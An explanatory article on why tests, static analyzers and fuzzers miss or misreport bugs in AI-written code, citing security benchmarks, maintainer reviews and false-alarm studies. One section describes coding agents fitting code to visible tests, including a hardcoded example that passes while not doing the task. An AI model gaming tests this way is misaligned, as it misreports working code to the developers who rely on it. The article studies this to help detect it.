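Django, a Python framework for building websites, has an internal function that checks a password against a scrambled copy. The scrambling is deliberately slow, to hinder attackers who guess passwords in bulk. If an account has no usable password, the secure version of the function still does the slow scrambling before rejecting the attempt. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an agent running Claude 4 Sonnet write this function, and its version rejected such attempts immediately. The result is correct, but an attacker who measures the response time can work out which usernames exist.

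A test that checks only the function's output can't distinguish the two versions. Checking whether the function performed the slow step would reveal the difference, but only someone who knows about timing attacks would write that test.

Tests can also miss keys left in the code. Exposed secrets accounted for close to half of the critical findings in Theori's scan. Some were default keys, like those in quick-start templates, that web applications use to sign the tokens that prove a user has logged in. Login works with a default key, so the tests pass, but anyone who knows the key can forge a token.

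Some benchmarks run separate security tests to measure how often working code is insecure. *BaxBench* (2025) has models write the server side of web applications, tests whether the applications work and then attacks them. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, wrote correct code in 62% of cases. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of each model's correct programs.

Zhao and colleagues built the SusVibes benchmark from 186 features of real Python projects that people had first implemented insecurely and later repaired. The researchers remove each feature, and an agent writes it again from a description that leaves out the security requirement. A task qualifies only if the old, vulnerable version passes the functional tests and fails the security tests, while the repaired version passes both. The functional tests in every task therefore miss a real vulnerability, even though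 each task has 67 such tests on average.

Endor Labs, a security company, runs an extended version of SusVibes. In the table below, the first row comes from Zhao and colleagues, the second from Endor Labs' *AI Code Security Benchmark*, and the last two from Compagna's *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026). The final column is derived from the two before it.

| Agent and model | Date | Passes functional tests | Also passes security tests | Share of working solutions that fail security tests |
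|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 2025 | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 87% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 87.2% | 36.9% | 58% |

Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.6 have similar functional scores, but Fable 5.1 wrote secure solutions more than three times as often. The functional tests alone would have shown almost none of that improvement, and they would not have shown that most of the working solutions still had the security vulnerability.

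The 58% does not apply to generated code in general, because Zhao and colleagues selected features that a person had already got wrong. The original developers' first versions would all fail the security tests. The repairs are also public, so a model may have been trained on them. Endor Labs therefore discounts solutions it judges to be copied or memorized, which lowered the secure score of another model, Claude Opus 5, from 46.4% to 32.4%. A language model makes the final decision about what counts as memorized, so the ranking depends partly on how reliable that model is.

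Naming the type of weakness to avoid improved security only slightly. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent running Claude 4 Sonnet exactly which category to avoid, the share of secure solutions rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, while the share of working ones fell from 57.0% to 55.4%. When the agent had to pick the likely weaknesses itself, 14.5% of solutions were secure and 50.0% worked. A category is much less specific than a testable requirement. "Information exposure", for instance, doesn't specify that a password check must take the same time for every account.

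Agents can write their own security tests before submitting code. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the smaller Qwen 3.5 35B on SusVibes tasks. Qwen's working solutions were less often secure, and it was less than half as likely to plan and test for the hidden security requirement. Wang and colleagues conclude that such agents stop once the functional tests pass.

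Writing safeguards may do more for security than having the agent test more. Among GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions, writing or running a relevant security test correlated only weakly with being secure (r = 0.20), while writing the relevant safeguard correlated more strongly (r = 0.47). These correlations come from one model's work, but they make sense because an agent that can identify which attack to test for can already identify what to defend against, and the test doesn't help if the agent gets the defence wrong.

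### Right output from code that maintainers reject

Code can also work and still be hard to maintain. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes an experiment on SWE-bench Verified, whose tests usually do check the requested change. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five models and decided whether they would accept each one into the project, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. Most of the patches had passed the tests.

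Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted 68% of these. METR expressed each model's acceptance rate as a share of that 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the scores from the automated tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches, after allowing for their inconsistency.

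The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches failed to solve the reported problem or broke other code, and stricter tests could have caught many of those. Others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Automatic tools can enforce formatting rules, but tests reveal little about design. If a model copies the same calculation into three places, the program gives the same results as it would with one shared function. The duplication causes a problem months later, when somebody corrects two of the copies and overlooks the third.

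The figure of one half is probably too pessimistic for an agent that works with a reviewer. The models had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after feedback. METR expects that better instructions would solve many of the quality problems, and the newest model in the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is a year old. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made acceptance easier.

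### Code fitted to the visible tests

An agent that can see the tests, run them and revise its code until they pass may write code that passes the tests without doing the task. The following version of `count_pages` passes both earlier tests, which expect 3 pages for 25 items and 2 pages for 20 items, at ten per page.

```python
def count_pages(total, size):
    if (total, size) == (25, 10):
        return 3
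    return 2
```

The two tests also cover 100% of the function's statements and branches. A third test with 21 items exposes the bug, because the function returns 2 pages instead of 3.

Few programs are this crude. More often, the code handles the tested cases and similar ones but fails on anything unusual, or it catches every error and returns a default value that happens to satisfy the tests. A reader may take such code for an honest simplification, sometimes correctly.

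Developers can guard against code that fits only the tests the model can see by keeping some tests hidden or by generating fresh inputs after the model has finished. Hidden tests lose their value if the model is given their results and can keep trying, because its code may then come to fit those tests too.

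## How static analysis finds bugs, and where its false alarms come from

Some flaws that tests miss are visible in the program's code. For example, anyone reading `list_transactions` can see that it pastes the account number into a database query, without having to run it with a malicious number. A static analyser therefore doesn't need an input that triggers the bug, and it can examine the error-handling code that tests rarely reach.

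### Types, lint rules and patterns

A type checker works out what kind of value each expression produces and reports operations that those kinds of value don't support. If `account_no` were a whole number, the checker would reject the line that joins it to text. It would accept `page * size`, because multiplying two whole numbers is allowed even when the result is the wrong offset.

A linter checks code for common mistakes, such as unused variables or error handlers that silently ignore every error. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a change that the coding agent Devin made to Firecrawl, a web-scraping tool. Devin's code passed on a variable called `cache` that the function had not defined, so the program would crash whenever it reached that line. The maintainer took 42 days to fix it. A linter can report an undefined name immediately, regardless of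 what the function is meant to do.

Pattern matching looks for a particular shape of code, such as a database call whose query joins several strings. This finds the injection flaw in `list_transactions`. Unfortunately, it also flags the standard repair:

```python
source = "FROM transactions WHERE account_no = ?"
total = db.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) " + source, (account_no,)).fetchone()[0]
```

The database now receives the account number separately and never treats it as part of the command. The code still joins two strings, but the programmer wrote both of them, so the alarm is false. To tell the two versions apart, an analyser has to work out where the strings come from.

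### Following the account number

Data-flow analysis tracks how values move through a program. To do this, tools such as CodeQL and Joern first convert the code into a database of its structure. According to *Sifting the Noise* (2026), this database includes the possible orders of execution and the dependencies between parts of the program.

Taint analysis is a data-flow analysis that tracks untrusted values. Its rules list the places where such values enter the program (sources), the operations where they could do damage (sinks) and the functions that make them harmless (sanitising functions). Suppose the bank's website calls the original `list_transactions` like this:

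```python
def show_page(request, db):
    account_no = request.args["account"]
    return list_transactions(db, request.user_id, account_no, 1, 10)
```

The analysis then proceeds as follows.

1. **Source.** The rules treat everything in `request.args` as untrusted because visitors to the website can put anything there. The analyser marks `account_no` as tainted.
2. **Propagation.** `show_page` passes the value to `list_transactions`, which joins it to other text and stores the result in a variable (confusingly for this purpose, one called `source`). Text that contains tainted text is also tainted, so the mark spreads to this variable and then to the complete query.
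3. **Sink.** The rules list the first argument of `db.execute` as a sink, because the database runs it as a command. Tainted text reaches it, so the analyser raises an alarm and shows the path from the request to the query.

The function runs two queries with the same tainted text, so a tool may report this one flaw twice. In the repaired version, the account number reaches `db.execute` only as its second argument, which is not a sink, so the alarm disappears.

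The bank could also keep the original query and first pass the account number through its own function, `check_format`, which rejects anything except letters, digits and hyphens. If the rules list `check_format` as a sanitising function, the analyser removes the taint and reports nothing. If they don't, the analyser raises a false alarm. If `check_format` is listed but has a bug that lets quotation marks through, the analyser misses the injection.

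Suppose Ana requests Ben's account through the repaired function, which still lacks an ownership check. The account number reaches the database by the same harmless route as her own would. Comparing Ana with the account's owner would not change that route, so taint analysis for SQL injection gives the same result with or without the check. The bank could write a special rule requiring an ownership check before every query on this table. A general-purpose rule set can't require one before every query, because many tables hold data that anyone may read.

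### Calculating with ranges of values

Abstract interpretation can find the crash on a page size of 0, even though the crash involves no dangerous text. Embedded Computing Design's *Embracing Static Analysis in the AI Era* (2026) describes this technique as simulating all possible executions of a program by approximating the values of its variables. One common approximation is a range.

In `list_transactions`, `size` can be any whole number, including 0, so the analyser warns that `total / size` may divide by zero. If the programmer adds a line above the division that rejects sizes below 1, the range at the division becomes "1 or more" and the warning goes away. The analyser has then shown that no page size can cause this crash, which testing could show only by trying infinitely many sizes.

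Ranges can also produce false alarms. The following function calculates an average, and `count` is a whole number.

```python
def average_amount(total, count):
    divisor = 0
    if count > 0:
        divisor = count
    if count > 0:
        return total / divisor
    return 0
```

This function never divides by zero, but a simple analyser warns that it might. After the first `if`, `divisor` is 0 on one path and at least 1 on the other, and the analyser merges these into "0 or more". It still uses that range at the division because it doesn't track that `divisor` equals `count` whenever `count` is positive. To crash, the program would have to skip the first `if` and enter the second, which would require `count` to be both positive and not positive.

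An analyser that examined each path separately would avoid this false alarm, but each independent `if` doubles the number of paths. Twenty in a row give over a million paths, and a loop can give infinitely many. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) attributes some false alarms in large projects to paths that can never run, and others to external libraries and other features that analysers model only roughly.

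### Why every analyser makes mistakes

Better engineering can remove particular false alarms, but no analyser can always be right. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that if some programs behave in a certain way when they run and others don't, no analyser can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way.

The reason is easiest to see from a two-line program:

```python
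other_program()
1 / 0
```

Suppose that `other_program` contains no division. The second line runs only if `other_program` finishes, so an analyser that could always determine whether a program divides by zero could also determine whether `other_program` ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

Rice's theorem applies to a program's behaviour, not its text, so a linter can determine without error whether a function declares a variable and never mentions it again. For questions about behaviour, every tool must miss some bugs, raise some false alarms or sometimes give no answer. The theorem still allows a tool to be right about nearly all the programs people write.

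In *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, Xie, Naik and colleagues define soundness as the ability to detect all possible errors of a certain class. A sound analyser for division by zero catches every such error, but it may raise any number of false alarms. A tool that flagged every division would be sound but useless. Xie and colleagues argue that designers have to balance the harm from missed bugs against computing time and the time users spend on false alarms. They expected people to adopt sound tools mainly where soundness took little extra computing or user time, or where a single missed bug could be catastrophic.

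Most analysers for ordinary software are deliberately unsound. The 2015 manifesto *In Defense of Soundiness* reports that its authors knew of no realistic whole-program tool without deliberate gaps. One such gap involves `eval`, a JavaScript function that runs text as code. If a sound analyser couldn't work out the text, it would assume that the call could do anything and raise alarms throughout the program. Practical tools may instead assume that the call does nothing.

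### What analysers report in generated code

*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison across models. It covers 65,663 Python solutions to contest problems, written by 73 models, mostly from 2025 or earlier. The study ran the analysers Pylint and SonarQube on the programs and used Radon to measure their size and complexity.

Most of the findings concerned style. For OpenAI's o3 in its high setting, Pylint reported 6.4 findings per correct solution on easy problems, of which 5.8 were breaches of coding conventions. On hard problems it reported 9.7, of which 8.0 were breaches of conventions. But the solutions to hard problems were about three times as long, so findings per 100 lines fell from 52 to 27. Models that solved similar numbers of problems could differ in the kinds of findings Pylint reported in their code.

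Even findings in Pylint's "error" category, which is meant for definite mistakes, may be false alarms. Among solutions to medium-difficulty problems that had passed their tests, Pylint reported an average of 0.64 errors per program for Claude Opus 4 and 0.06 for o3. Some may be real errors on paths that the tests never reached. Others may be false alarms about names that the contest's own code defines before running the solution. Huang and colleagues did not check the findings by hand.

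SonarQube found almost no security flaws. That says little about the models, because contest problems rarely involve databases, files or logins.

Liu and colleagues collected 302,600 commits (saved changes) by five coding assistants in 6,299 public repositories and ran analysers on the code before and after each commit. They attributed a finding to the assistant only if it was new and on a line the commit had changed. About 9% of commits introduced at least one finding, and there were 484,366 findings in total.

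| Kind of finding | Share of all findings | Most frequent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-maintain code | 89.3% | Error handler that catches too much |
| Incorrect code | 6.0% | Undefined name |
| Insecure code | 4.7% | File path built from changeable parts |

Undefined names made up 82% of the findings of incorrect code. This figure reflects what linters can recognise, since they report nothing for a function that skips the first ten transactions. In one of the insecure commits, which closely resembled `list_transactions`, GitHub Copilot put a user-supplied table name directly into an SQL query in a Microsoft project. The code stayed there for several weeks.

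The assistants' commits fixed slightly more maintainability findings than they introduced, but they introduced about 1.5 security findings for every one they fixed. Without the same counts for human commits, we can't tell whether the assistants write worse code than people do.

Other counts vary widely with the choice of code. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports 853 findings from the analyser Semgrep in 675 security-related pull requests. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) found that 98.5% of a different set of agents' pull requests left the number of vulnerabilities in the project unchanged. Because this is a net count, the 98.5% includes any pull request that removed one vulnerability and added another.

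### How many of the alarms are false

Two members of Liu's team checked 99 of the findings by hand and judged 85.9% to be real. But if the sample resembled the whole collection, only about five of the 99 concerned security. The figure mostly reflects the accuracy of lint rules, such as those that flag unused variables, which are easy to identify correctly.

Whether an alarm is false also depends on what counts as a real problem. In another project, Copilot wrote a command in a way that would let an attacker add further commands if its text ever came from outside the program. The text was fixed, so an attacker couldn't exploit it. Liu and colleagues include such code as "security debt" because a later change could make it dangerous, but someone looking only for exploitable vulnerabilities would call the alarm false.

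Du and colleagues measured a much higher false-alarm rate at Tencent, a Chinese technology company. Its in-house analyser, BkCheck, scans every commit, and developers inspect each alarm. Another reviewer then checks the alarms they judge false. The researchers collected alarms from the advertising division between September 2024 and June 2025, mostly in C and C++ code. They kept the three most common kinds and discarded alarms whose code was outdated or incomplete.

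| Kind of alarm | False | Real | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a pointer that points to nothing | 107 | 29 | 79% |
| Division by zero | 139 | 19 | 88% |
| Access beyond the end of an array | 82 | 57 | 59% |
| All three | 328 | 105 | 76% |

Du and colleagues put the share of false alarms above 90% when they include the discarded ones. Tencent had designed the tool to miss as few bugs as possible, which meant accepting more false alarms. Du and colleagues don't report how much of the code came from models, but an impossible path causes the same false alarm whether a person or a model wrote the code.

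In interviews, five Tencent developers and reviewers estimated that one inspection takes about ten minutes. If each real alarm takes one inspection and each false alarm two, the 433 alarms take about 127 hours to inspect, or 72 minutes per real bug. That may be worthwhile for a bug that could crash an advertising system. With nine false alarms for every real one, each real bug would take over three hours.

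The Tencent rate is high but not unusual. According to *Memoir* (2026), studies of security analysers on real projects often report that more than half of the alarms are false. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which well-known open-source analysers had false-alarm rates above 95% when looking for empty pointers in projects such as the Linux kernel. The contrast with the 14% in Liu and colleagues' sample fits Rice's theorem, because most lint rules concern the text of a program, while a warning about an empty pointer is a prediction about its behaviour.

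Developers who see too many false alarms start to ignore the reports, as they do with flaky tests. In *Soundness and completeness*, Meyer calls it a golden rule that "false alarms kill an analyzer". Du and colleagues collected the Tencent alarms mainly to test whether language models could filter out the false ones.

### The dispute over static-analysis reports

In March 2026, OpenAI launched Codex Security, an agent that searches a codebase for vulnerabilities and tries to reproduce them. According to StackHawk, which sells a competing kind of security test, OpenAI offered it to customers on several ChatGPT plans. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) explains why the agent doesn't begin with the results of a static analyser. (SAST, static application security testing, is the industry's name for static analysis that looks for security flaws.)

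OpenAI argues that the hardest vulnerabilities usually occur where code contains a security check that doesn't work. One of its examples is a website that checks an address, decodes it and then redirects the user there. Suppose the site should redirect only to its own pages, so it checks that the address starts with exactly one slash. An attacker submits `/%2Fevil.example`, which passes the check. Decoding then turns `%2F` into a second slash, and browsers treat `//evil.example` as the address of another website.

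Taint analysis handles this badly. If its rules count the check as a sanitising function, it misses the bug. If they don't, it catches the bug but also raises an alarm on the corrected code, which decodes the address before checking it. A rule that decoding makes text untrusted again would solve this case, but somebody has to foresee each such combination. OpenAI is right about this weakness, but it gives no figures to support the claim that most hard vulnerabilities are of this kind.

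A weakness in static analysis is not yet a reason to withhold its report from an agent that can look further. For that, OpenAI gives three reasons:

- The agent may spend too much effort on the places that the report lists and neglect the rest.
- The report contains assumptions, for instance about which checks work, that the agent may adopt without questioning them.
- OpenAI could no longer tell which vulnerabilities the agent had found by itself.

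The concern about measurement matters to OpenAI as a developer, but a customer wants the bugs found, whichever tool finds them. The other two reasons are plausible predictions about how a model behaves, but OpenAI reports no experiment that tests them. Both apply only if the agent sees the report at the start, so a team could let the agent search first and give it the report afterwards.

Companies that sell static analysers have argued the opposite of OpenAI's post, without naming it. Between them, two articles claim that static analysis is repeatable, auditable and cheap, and that it covers every line. *Managing LLM Code Security at Scale with Hybrid SAST* is from Veracode, which has also announced a partnership with a vendor of model-based scanning. The other, in Embedded Computing Design, is by Quentin Ochem, chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells analysers for safety-critical software.

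A static analyser has the advantage of giving the same result whenever it applies the same rules to the same code, so a new alarm after a change points to the change. Liu and colleagues' method of attributing findings to commits depends on this. But the analyser also repeats its false alarms and misses the same bugs each time.

The case for auditability is strong where the law or a customer requires it. Ochem points to safety standards for cars, aircraft and medical devices that demand reproducible evidence of systematic analysis. Codex Security also keeps records, and OpenAI tells users to check which areas a scan covered and which it deferred. An attack that the agent reproduces is better evidence of a bug than a match with a rule, but it doesn't help a manufacturer show that a specific check covered the whole program.

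Ochem claims that static analysis is orders of magnitude cheaper than having a model read an entire codebase, but he gives no prices. OpenAI's *FAQ* for Codex Security offers some support, saying that a first scan can take several hours, or several days for a large codebase. Neither source counts the time people spend reading the results. At Tencent's rate of 10 to 20 minutes per alarm, inspection could easily cost more than the scan.

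Veracode overstates the coverage of static analysis when it says that its kind of tool "verified every path from user input to query execution". An analyser can compare every line with every applicable rule, but *In Defense of Soundiness* gives good reason to doubt that it checks every path, because practical tools are designed to ignore some of what a program can do. The paper is eleven years old, but Veracode offers no evidence that it has closed these gaps in its tool.

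Veracode's evidence that language models overlook well-known vulnerabilities is also weaker than it looks. It cites pass rates of 15% and 12% for two kinds of injection flaw, but these appear to measure how often models *write* secure code, because the article describes the overall figure of 56% as the pass rate of generated code. A model that writes a flaw may still recognise it when asked to review the code.

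The two sides agree on more than their headlines suggest. Veracode concedes that an analyser has no pattern to match when an ownership check is missing, and that language models can notice the omission. In its FAQ, OpenAI credits static analysis with broad, repeatable coverage and says Codex Security does not replace it. They still disagree about whether an agent finds more vulnerabilities when it starts from an analyser's report. Settling that would require running the same agent on the same code with and without the report and counting the confirmed vulnerabilities. Neither OpenAI's post nor the articles by Veracode and Ochem contain such a comparison.

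## How fuzzing finds bugs, and what it cannot recognise

A fuzzer raises an alarm only after the program has failed, whereas a static analyser's alarm is a prediction that a programmer has to check. The fuzzer also saves the input that caused the failure, so anyone can repeat it. But it finds a bug only if it generates an input that triggers a failure, and only if software can detect that failure without being given a description of what the program is meant to do.

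### Searching with coverage as a guide

Purely random inputs rarely get far into a program. Suppose a program immediately rejects any file that doesn't begin with the letters `BANK`. About one random file in 4.3 billion (256⁴) gets through, so nearly every run tests only this check.

Coverage-guided fuzzers do better because they build on inputs that have already reached new code. This is how LLVM's *libFuzzer*, a fuzzer for C and C++ libraries, works. In simplified form, the loop looks like this:

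```python
corpus = list(seeds)                      # a few inputs to start from
reached = branches_run_by(seeds)
while time_left():
    data = mutate(random.choice(corpus))  # change, insert or delete bytes
    outcome, branches = run(harness, data)
    if outcome in ("crash", "hang"):
        report(data)
    elif branches - reached:              # a branch ran for the first time
        corpus.append(data)
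        reached |= branches
```

If the program compares the four letters one at a time, a file that begins with `B` gets one branch further than the others. The fuzzer keeps that file and mutates it until a copy begins with `BA`, and so on. If every mutation replaces one of the first four bytes with a random value, each letter takes about 1,024 attempts, so all four take about 4,100 instead of 4.3 billion. The fuzzer can skip these attempts if it starts with a seed file that already begins with `BANK`.

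### Connecting the fuzzer to the program

A fuzzer produces strings of bytes, but `list_transactions` expects a database, a user, an account number and two whole numbers. The code that bridges this gap is the harness. According to Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, a harness has to turn the bytes into suitable arguments, call the functions in a meaningful order, handle errors and release any memory it used. A harness for the bank's function can be very short:

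```python
def harness(data):
    if len(data) < 2:
        return
    page = data[0] + 1     # 1 to 256
    size = data[1]         # 0 to 255
    list_transactions(db, "ana", "A-1", page, size)
```

One byte value in 256 is zero, so after 1,000 random inputs there is a 98% chance that the fuzzer has tried a page size of 0. The function then divides by zero, Python raises an error, and the fuzzer reports the bytes that caused it. Coverage doesn't help here, because the function has no branches to discover.

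The fuzzer misses the wrong offset because returning the wrong transactions raises no error. It would also miss the lack of an ownership check, even if the harness varied the user, because the function would answer Ben's request for Ana's account without an error.

This harness can't find the SQL injection either, because it never changes the account number. One that changed it would eventually send a single quotation mark, which breaks the query and makes the database raise an error. The report would show only a malformed query, but a programmer who traced the cause would find the injection.

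### Why a sanitizer's report is strong evidence

Python raises an error when a program reads past the end of a list. But a C program that reads past the end of an array often keeps running with whatever data is there, so the fuzzer does not detect the bug. Programmers therefore compile extra checks, called sanitizers, into a program before they fuzz it.

*SoK* (2018), a survey of sanitizers, found that AddressSanitizer was the most widely adopted. AddressSanitizer tracks which memory the program may use, surrounds each block with a forbidden zone, and marks a block as forbidden once the program releases it. It stops the program at the first access to forbidden memory and reports where the access happened. It could catch the use of released memory in the JSON library jansson as soon as an attempt to add an entry failed.

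Accessing forbidden memory is wrong in any C program, whatever the program is for. The documentation of Clang, a compiler that includes AddressSanitizer, states that the tool "does not produce false alarms". This is nearly true. *UBfuzz* (2024) counted only 29 reports of sanitizers giving wrong results over five years in two major compiler projects, and about two thirds were about false alarms. Missed errors are harder to notice, so they are probably underreported. For example, AddressSanitizer may miss an access that jumps over the forbidden zone and lands in another valid block.

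People who use language models to find bugs also rely on this kind of evidence. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that all 112 bugs Anthropic sent to Firefox's developers from its tests of Claude Opus 4.6 proved real, and they credit tools such as AddressSanitizer for this.

### Crashes that are the harness's fault

A sanitizer can detect an illegal memory access, but not which code contains the mistake. Suppose a library function writes text into a block of memory, and its caller supplies both the block and its size. If a harness supplies 10 bytes but gives the size as 100, the function writes past the end. AddressSanitizer then reports an illegal access inside the library, although the mistake is in the harness.

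When tools write harnesses automatically, such mistakes can cause far more crashes than real bugs do. *FuzzAgent* (2026) reports that 94% to over 99% of the crashes from three earlier generators were false alarms, compared with 20% of its own after an added step that analyses each crash. These figures come from the developers of a competing tool, but *CKGFuzzer* (2024) also attributed 168 of its own 199 distinct crashes to misuse of the library. It counted doubtful cases as misuse, so the true number may be somewhat lower.

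Experienced developers make these mistakes less often. Sheng and colleagues used a model-based tool to audit 586 harnesses from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service that continuously fuzzes over 1,000 open-source projects. The tool found faults in 53 of them (9%), and the projects' maintainers had confirmed 45 of these when the paper appeared. Fourteen of the faulty harnesses caused false crashes.

A faulty harness can also hide a real bug. One harness for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, called the library's functions in the wrong order. After Sheng and colleagues corrected the order, the fuzzer found an illegal memory read that had been in OpenSSL for more than 25 years.

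Other false alarms come from inputs that can't occur in the finished program. The bank's web page calls `list_transactions` with a fixed page size of 10, so no visitor to that page can cause the division by zero, but the harness calls the function directly. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) reports 43 false crashes alongside 15 real ones, and attributes most of the false ones to calls that a library's internal functions were never meant to receive. Some harnesses skipped a required setup step, and others passed impossible arguments.

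Sheng and colleagues want harnesses to use a library's public functions wherever possible, and they treat a crash that only internal functions can cause as outside the threat model. That is sensible for outsiders reporting bugs to a busy project. But the bank's own programmers may still want to fix the division by zero, because the next version of the page might let visitors choose the page size.

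### Two versions that must agree

A harness can detect wrong results as well as crashes if it includes its own oracle. *How Effective Are They?* (2023) compared human-written and model-written harnesses on 78 tasks. In 15 of these, the human-written harnesses contained at least one check for wrong results, while none of the model-written ones did. The models are now three years out of date, but even the human experts usually checked only for crashes.

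Differential fuzzing uses another program as its oracle. It runs both programs on the same inputs and reports every input on which their results differ. Suppose the bank has an older version of `list_transactions` that works but is slow. As soon as the fuzzer requests page 1 of an account with any transactions, the results differ, which exposes the wrong offset. If the harness also varies the user, and the old version rejects requests from users who don't own the account, the fuzzer also finds the missing ownership check.

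If the old version lacks the check too, both versions answer strangers and the fuzzer reports nothing. The comparison can also raise false alarms, as an overly strict test can, for instance when the two versions put tied results in a different order.

The method suits refactoring, where a programmer or model rewrites code to make it faster or simpler without changing what it does. The original code serves as the specification. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, used the method to measure how often models accidentally change a program's behaviour. They took 364 Python programs from three benchmarks and asked six models to make each one faster and, separately, simpler. They told the models to return the code unchanged if they couldn't improve it safely.

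That produced 4,368 refactorings. The researchers removed 830 that didn't compile or took too long, and compared the rest with the originals on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs each. They counted any difference in output as a change in behaviour. They then ran the benchmark's own tests on the refactorings whose behaviour had changed.

| Benchmark | Tests per program | Refactorings compared | Behaviour changed | Changed, but passed the tests |
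|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 | 69 (20.7%) |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 | 42 (21.6%) |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 | 91 (22.4%) |
| All | | 3,538 | 933 | 202 (21.7%) |

The existing tests missed 202 of 933 behaviour changes, more than one in five. APPS has seven times as many tests per program as MBPP, but its tests missed a slightly larger share. APPS programs are more complex, and Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of the tests follow the same paths through the code.

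For a developer who relies on tests, the share of passing refactorings that are wrong is more useful. About 7% of the refactorings that passed (202 of 2,807) had changed the program's behaviour, assuming that all 2,605 that agreed with the original on every generated input also passed the tests.

The models changed behaviour in 19% (GPT-4o) to 35% (Codestral) of their refactorings. All six are much weaker than current models, so these rates are weak evidence of what an agent would do today. The share of these changes that tests miss depends more on the tests and should stay relevant for longer, though stronger models may make subtler mistakes. That share excludes refactorings that didn't compile, which any test would have caught.

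Agreement on 2,000 inputs doesn't prove that two programs are equivalent. Dristi and Dwyer's *DIFUZZI* (2026) describes a later tool that automates the method, with a model writing the code that turns bytes into valid inputs. Dristi and Dwyer tested it on pairs of independently written solutions to the same problem. The fuzzer found a difference in 92% of the pairs that the benchmark's tests had shown to differ. It missed the differences in the other 8% within its limit of 1,000 inputs or 60 seconds.

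Three language models judged the same pairs by reading them and recognised between 51% and 82% as different. When the models were asked for inputs that would prove the difference, the best model's inputs produced different outputs 86% of the time, and the worst model's 11%. The fuzzer's examples are always right, because it reports an input only after running both versions and getting different outputs. However, it compares only returned or printed results, not changes to files, and it counts a crash by both versions on the same input as agreement.

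### Rules that hold for every input

A round-trip check needs only two functions that should undo each other, not a second version. If the bank's software can export transactions to a file and import them again, the imported list should equal the original. A fuzzer can try descriptions that contain commas, quotation marks or line breaks, which exports often handle badly. The check misses errors that cancel out. If the export writes amounts in cents where the file format requires euros, and the import also reads them as cents, the lists match, but other programs that follow the format will misread the amounts.

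Property-based testing generalises this idea. The programmer writes a rule that should hold for all inputs of a certain kind, and a tool generates inputs to find one that breaks it. The following example uses Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests, to check that the pages `list_transactions` returns for an account together contain every transaction once and in order.

```python
@given(n=integers(0, 200), size=integers(1, 50))
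def test_pages_give_everything(n, size):
    db = make_db("A-1", ids=range(1, n + 1))
    _, pages = list_transactions(db, "ana", "A-1", 1, size)
    seen = []
    for page in range(1, pages + 1):
        rows, _ = list_transactions(db, "ana", "A-1", page, size)
        seen += [row[0] for row in rows]
    assert seen == list(range(1, n + 1))
```

Nobody had to work out what belongs on any particular page. The rule fails for every account with at least one transaction, because the function always skips the first page of rows. Hypothesis then looks for a simpler input that still fails. It should end up with one transaction and a page size of 1, for which the function returns an empty page, and this is much easier to debug than 187 transactions at 23 per page.

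A correct rule can still miss bugs. A function that put all transactions on page 1 and left the other pages empty would satisfy this rule, so the bank would also need a rule that no page exceeds the requested size. To catch the missing ownership check, the bank could require that the function refuse every user who doesn't own the account. A programmer or a model could propose this rule, and the function would break it on the first test.

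Property-based testing differs from ordinary fuzzing mostly in how programmers use it. They usually run property-based tests for a few seconds along with their other tests, while a fuzzer may run for days, guided by code coverage. A fuzzing harness that asserts a property combines the two.

### Running the faulty line without triggering the bug

Even a perfect oracle can't detect a bug until some input triggers it. *The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that separates triggering a bug from detecting it. Its developers put real, previously fixed bugs back into open-source programs and added a small check next to each one. The check records when a run reaches the faulty code and when the values in memory satisfy the condition for the fault.

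In one experiment, three fuzzers ran on nine programs for 24 hours. Of the 127 bugs in the benchmark, the fuzzers reached 77 and triggered 43. For the other 34 bugs they reached, they ran the faulty code but never with the values that trigger the bug. A coverage report would have shown those lines as tested.

An extreme example comes from the video library FFmpeg. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old vulnerability in a line of FFmpeg code that automated testing tools had "hit five million times without ever catching the problem". Anthropic did not explain in the announcement who counted the hits or how, and Carlini and colleagues do not repeat the figure in their more technical account of the flaw. There is better evidence for the flaw itself, since PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that FFmpeg thanked Anthropic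 for working patches.

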